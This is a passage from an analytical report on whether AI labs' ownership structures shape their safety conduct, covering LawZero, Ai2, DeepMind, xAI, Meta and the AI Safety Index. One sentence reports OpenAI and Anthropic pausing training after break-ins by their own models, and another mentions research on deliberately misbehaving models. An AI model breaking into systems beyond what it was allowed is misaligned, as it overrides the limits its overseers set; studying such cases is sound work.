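LawZero's first US$30 million was enough to fund it for about 18 months. Grants from the Gates Foundation and others brought the total to more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to LawZero (2025). Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026. That September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025 (at C$1.40 to the US dollar).

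LawZero has said it is a non-profit so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The Canadian and German governments will now probably supply most of its money. Their ministers want safe AI, but in LawZero's announcement (2026) they also mentioned jobs and "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. LawZero will build its computing infrastructure in Canada and open an office in Berlin.

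None of this shows that either government has influenced the design of Scientist AI. Having two government funders also gives LawZero some protection, because it would still have some funding if one withdrew. The risk of government influence will be greater if LawZero publishes a warning that embarrasses a national AI company, or if a new government in either country wants faster results.

### What companies and universities choose to study

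Four labs are too few for a statistical comparison. The nearest substitute is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compares the published research of companies and universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. The study classes 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, a sorting done with the help of an OpenAI model. It splits credit for joint papers by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper.

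Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives steer companies away from studying the harm their products do in use. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk subjects and found them in 4% of 1,527 company papers and 6% of 3,578 university papers. The percentages in the table are their counts divided by each group's total.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
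| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Disclosure, persuasion, marketing and copyright | 20 (1.3%) | 50 (1.4%) |

The whole difference comes from medicine and misinformation. On the other subjects together, companies have a slightly larger share (3.5% against 3.2%). The argument about incentives fits the fact that companies publish relatively more on accuracy, which customers notice and pay for. It fits medicine less well, because many universities have medical schools and hospitals and would study it anyway.

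Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability as a whole, 16% compared with 12%. This doesn't necessarily mean they care more about safety, because Strauss and colleagues could count only the research each group chose to publish. A company that publishes its safety research but keeps its commercially valuable research secret will seem to do mostly safety research.

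Universities are an imperfect stand-in for charitable labs. Berkeley and Washington are state-owned. At all six, hundreds of professors choose their own subjects and compete for grants and publications, while a lab's managers can direct everyone towards one model. Universities also don't have to decide when to release a frontier model. The two groups overlap too, because Farhadi and the two researchers who joined Microsoft with him are keeping their posts at the University of Washington. Anyone updating the study would have to decide whether to count their papers as the university's or Microsoft's.

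### Choosing differently, and doing so at the frontier

There is fairly good evidence that labs without shareholders choose different work. Ai2 and EleutherAI publish training data that most companies keep secret, and LawZero is trying to build an AI that does not act. The evidence is much less favorable on whether such labs can do this with models as capable as those of the leading companies.

Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months, or about $191 million a day. The table shows how long each sum would cover these payments, with other currencies converted at approximate exchange rates.

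| Money | Amount | Time it would cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EleutherAI's yearly revenue | $2.8 million | 21 minutes |
| Ai2's spending in 2024 | $145 million | 18 hours |
| Five years of US government and Nvidia support for Ai2's project | $152 million | 19 hours |
| Government funding promised to LawZero | About $214 million | 27 hours |
| Kyutai's launch funding | About $350 million | 44 hours |

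Much of Anthropic's bill is for running Claude for customers, not for research. But even if only a tenth were for research, Ai2's entire 2024 budget would cover that tenth for about a week. The Fund for Science and Technology's $3.1 billion would cover the full bill for 16 days.

Clark says Ai2's projects show that a lab can "be open and still operate at the frontier". Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo until mid-2026, disagrees. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he calls Olmo "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of similar size, and says that openly published methods for the later stages of training are falling further behind. Lambert is more convincing here because he admires Ai2 and is describing the limits of his own work.

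He also thinks Olmo was influential without being at the frontier, because students and researchers elsewhere build on it. Much useful science doesn't need the largest model. LawZero is less able to rely on small models, because a guardrail has to interpret the actions of the agent it checks, and a weak predictor might miss the danger in a clever plan. So even a charity with no products has a reason to want more computing power.

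Lambert's account also shows that competition can affect a lab with almost nothing to sell. In one project, Ai2 tried to beat Meta's training methods, and he regrets that Ai2 was slow to respond when other labs built models that reason step by step. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by July 2025 but took longer, partly because it got the chance to train a bigger version. Newhouse would expect this of a non-profit whose staff care about quality and prestige. Because the delay was meant to improve the model, it is little evidence of whether Ai2 would hold one back for safety.

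These labs have similar legal forms but differ in how much they work on safety. It is LawZero's whole purpose and one of EleutherAI's three main areas, while Clark's priorities for Ai2 focus more on science and understanding how models behave. In its safety research, EleutherAI is looking for safeguards that survive further training, because anyone with an open model's weights can train it further and remove its safeguards.

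None of the four labs has publicly faced a choice between releasing a highly dangerous model and giving up a large income. They would lose less money than a company would by withholding such a model, but a donor who had paid for it might still want it released. Ai2 and EleutherAI publish their weights, so a release would also be harder for them to reverse than for a company that sells access.

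## AI labs with ordinary owners

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI division have no charity or independent trust above them. If they behave as OpenAI and Anthropic do, a special structure probably doesn't explain that behaviour. Two of them came close to having such a structure. DeepMind's managers asked Google for a more independent legal form but didn't get it, and xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year before it gave up that status.

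### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Google bought the London research lab DeepMind for more than $500 million in 2014. DeepMind's senior managers then negotiated for years for an independent legal structure for their sensitive research, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups among the options.

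Google ended the talks in April 2021. It had paid for the lab and was still covering its losses, so these options made no financial sense. If DeepMind had become a non-profit, Google would in effect have been its main donor, with no claim on the profit. OpenAI's founders had an easier choice in 2015 because nobody owned a claim on its profits, whereas DeepMind's founders had already sold theirs and needed either Google's consent or a buyer with enough money to buy the lab back.

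DeepMind got an ethics board to review its work, made up mostly of Google executives, instead of independence. Such a board can catch mistakes, but most of its members work for the company that wants the product. Five years later, the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) still found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. The index is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI's risks.

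DeepMind has since become more closely integrated with its owner. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups. DeepMind's accounts for 2024 describe its business as research and development for other companies in the group, so its owner is also its main customer. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Google named no successor, and Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

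In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed that power was moving to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and control of its research. But Google can withdraw that autonomy whenever it likes. A separate legal structure would have made this harder.

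### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, five years after he left OpenAI's board. Future of Life Institute researchers reconstructed the history of xAI's legal form.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March 2023 | xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company |
| April 2023 | It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC |
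| May 2024 | It ended that status without announcing the change |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | It still called itself a benefit corporation in court, in a lawsuit against OpenAI |
| August 2025 | The change became public |
| February 2026 | Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion |

As a Nevada benefit corporation, xAI was required to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder. Nevada's attorney general can also sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its purpose, a power Delaware's attorney general lacks over public benefit corporations. Changing its legal form ended these duties for xAI, but the company has not publicly explained the change. It may have wanted to avoid the duties or to have a more conventional structure for investors.

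Benefit corporation status seems to have had little visible effect on xAI's conduct. For more than a year, outsiders didn't notice that xAI no longer had it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a fact sheet that still listed xAI as a benefit corporation. xAI also published its first draft of safety rules in February 2025, nine months after it had become an ordinary company again.

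Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that his own company, xAI, has this risk (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). The admission was awkward for xAI, but it supported his argument that OpenAI should have stayed a charity.

### Meta and its founder

A special class of shares gives Mark Zuckerberg most of the votes at Meta, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Like Anthropic's founders, he has little to fear from a hostile bidder or impatient investors. But Meta's charter does not commit him to a public benefit, and no trustees elect his directors. Meta's published safety rules don't give its board power over releases either.

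Meta's policy on openness has followed Zuckerberg's views. In 2024 he argued that releasing a model's weights was safer than keeping them secret, because more people could inspect the model. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models' weights it released. The motive for this caution could be safety, commerce or both, as with OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights private.

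In September 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If so, a company with an ordinary legal form and a controlling founder accepted a delay for safety, as OpenAI did when its Safety and Security Committee asked for two delays. The evidence in both cases comes from people inside the companies. Zuckerberg also had a reason to mention the delay, because an example of a company restraining itself supported his suggestion that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

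### Conduct on the five priorities

| Priority | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of release | Missed three deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro | Little public evidence | Says it delayed a Muse model for safety |
| Safety work | 40 papers on extreme risks, 2023 to May 2026 | None found | 9 papers |
| Openness | Does not publish its chatbot's standing instructions | Publishes some of them | Does not publish them; now selective about releasing weights |
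| Products | Gemini for classified military use | Military sales "without ideological constraints" | Companion chatbots, some of them sexual |
| Willingness to stop | Removed its pledge to pause | Promises to shut a system down in some emergencies | Removed its instruction to stop at the highest risk level |

Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan said Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because Google had neglected the model's ability to write code, so a late release is not necessarily a sign of caution. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave little weight to xAI's promise to shut systems down. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that linked a worrying test result to a decision about release. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children on a large scale.

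Meta has problems that its models' test scores don't measure. One reviewer pointed to a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and others criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging it. But Meta let outside evaluators test versions of Muse Spark, a 2026 model, before its release.

US military use offers the most useful comparison of products, because all the leading American labs faced much the same choice. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and lost the contract. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

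A charity's control therefore did not set OpenAI apart from the ordinary companies. Anthropic's refusal cost it money, but nobody has shown that the trust, rather than the founders, was responsible for this or its other decisions. The refusal also did not keep Anthropic out of warfare altogether. Reviewers for the index criticised its reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran, and Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in the strike.

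Google promised in 2018, after staff protests, not to build AI for weapons, but removed the promise in February 2025. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the 2026 agreement, an AI safety researcher resigned over it, and some of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for a union, but Google kept the agreement. The signatories were a small fraction of Google's workforce, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, with their own money at stake.

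Promises to pause have weakened under every kind of ownership. In the first version of its safety rules, Google DeepMind said it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if its safeguards fell behind. The second version said only that its response might involve a pause, and the third dropped the commitment. For models at the critical risk level, Meta replaced an instruction to stop development with "Develop with Mitigations". OpenAI's rules let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's February policy made a pause depend on its lead over rivals.

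Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have built a lasting replacement. Competition explains the pattern better than ownership does, because a charity-controlled company, a company with a trust and two ordinary companies all weakened their pledges. But OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their training after break-ins by their models, so a lab with a weaker written promise may still pause training.

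The companies' public positions on a slowdown don't correspond to their type of ownership either. Hassabis, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said they would support a pause on condition that other companies and countries stop too. Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay on pacing development, according to the news agency ANI. Zuckerberg was the most doubtful of these leaders.

### How the AI Safety Index works

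The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies, because it thinks competition may reward profit over safety. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. Institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, harm already caused, plans for extreme risks and governance. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall score.

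Company structure is one of the four indicators in the governance area. According to the reviewers' instructions, public benefit status and caps on profit "create legally binding constraints that can override short-term financial pressures". A comparison of grades is supposed to test whether such structures restrain a lab, but if reviewers follow the instructions, companies with these structures will get better grades partly because they have them.

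If reviewers gave all the governance indicators equal weight, structure would count for a quarter of a sixth, or about 4%, of the overall score. Moving from an F to an A on structure would then add 4/24, or 0.17. But reviewers could choose their own weights, so it is safer to remove the whole governance area by multiplying the overall score by six, subtracting the governance score and dividing by five. The institute published governance scores only as letters, apparently rounded down, so the last column gives a range.

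| Company | Overall grade and score | Governance grade | Score without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 2.53 to 2.59 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 2.28 to 2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | 2.01 to 2.07 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 1.24 to 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 0.64 to 0.78 |
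| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.26 to 0.40 |

The ranking stays the same. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.65 to about 0.5, and OpenAI's small lead over Google DeepMind hardly changes. The circular indicator therefore has only a modest direct effect. It could also have an indirect effect, since the reviewers knew which company they were grading, and someone who admired Anthropic's trust might have judged its other work more kindly. The size of any such effect can't be determined from the grades.

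The other three governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Google has ordinary owners, but its written policy scored about as well as the others, with 5.6 out of 10 from the institute, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic's and 5.4 for OpenAI's. Google's practice was weaker than its policy, with complaints of retaliation against staff.

Differences among the ordinary companies are much larger than the difference between them and OpenAI. Google DeepMind scored 1.68 points more than Mistral but only 0.27 less than OpenAI. Grades can also change without a change of owner. In the December edition, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By July, Meta had risen to fourth, with Zuckerberg in control throughout, and xAI had fallen to seventh. SpaceX bought xAI between the two editions, which might have contributed to its fall, but xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey.

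Companies that disclose little get lower grades because reviewers rely mostly on what companies publish about themselves. Four of the nine companies didn't return the survey, and all four are among the bottom five. The index therefore measures openness about safety as well as safety itself. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed.

### Who publishes safety research

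*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways to train models on human feedback, and another 24% dealt with understanding what happens inside a model. Only one paper involved building a deliberately misbehaving model to test safety methods on, and none dealt with the risks of several AI systems interacting.

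Delaney and colleagues thought three incentives helped explain where companies put their effort. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, does more than one of these. The incentives apply equally to a company controlled by a charity and one with ordinary shareholders, because both have customers and regulators.

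The study also predicted that research on deliberately misbehaving models might progress slowly without outside money, because companies had little to gain from it. That now looks too pessimistic, since by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had staff mentoring outside researchers on the subject. The prediction may have failed because the companies' incentives changed, or because staff cared about the problem anyway, which the study did not consider because it deliberately left values out of its analysis.

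The Future of Life Institute has extended a separate list of papers on extreme risks to the end of May 2026.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to May | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 |

Google DeepMind published more of this research than OpenAI, although Google's shareholders have a claim on all of its profit and a charity controls OpenAI. Anthropic published the most, and its lead comes mainly from papers published in 2025. Alibaba published four papers, and the institute found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The counts don't account for a lab's size or each paper's importance, and they exclude unpublished work. Still, they are strong evidence that ordinary owners will pay for safety research.

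### Why the comparison is weak

Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies in the index with special structures, hold the top two places. If the ranking were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 36, or less than 3%. By the usual statistical standard, that looks like a real effect.

But the calculation wrongly treats the nine companies as independent. Anthropic's founders took many of OpenAI's ideas with them when they left. If the two labs count as one family, there are eight cases, and that family has a one in eight chance of coming first, which is not remarkable.

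The founders also chose their own structures, so the comparison has the same selection problem as studies of hospitals. People who worry about AI may set up a trust and also spend more on safety, even if the trust has no effect. DeepMind helps separate motive from structure because its leaders wanted a special structure and didn't get one. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of all three leading labs, which hold the top three places in the index. The founders' motives therefore fit the ranking at least as well as legal structure does.

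Founders' motives don't fully explain the ranking either. Musk told the jury that he had helped to start OpenAI as a non-profit partly because he worried about AI safety, yet xAI is near the bottom. The top three labs also have plenty of money and some of the most capable models, so they can afford large safety teams and have more dangerous abilities to test for. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of motive, money and structure.

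The labs also compete for the same people. In one week in June 2026, Google lost a co-leader of its Gemini project to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues were hurrying to join labs that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich. Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's planned one thus affected pay and morale at Google. If researchers move to a lab because of its reputation for safety, its safety work may improve while the work at the lab they left gets worse. Comparing the two labs would then overstate the effect of structure.

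Some AI labs also have financial and technical ties to their competitors. Google is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so it profits when Anthropic does well. Musk testified that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026). Some of Grok's behaviour may therefore come from decisions made at OpenAI.

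New laws are making the companies more alike, because they apply whether or not a developer has shareholders. California and Illinois require frontier developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to protect those who go to the authorities. Illinois also requires independent audits, and the European Union has its own safety rules for the largest models. As the deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety rules, some of which an ordinary company might never have written voluntarily.

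Governments have also begun to decide when some models can be used. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. A researcher comparing release dates without knowing about the orders could mistake the government's decision for the company's caution.
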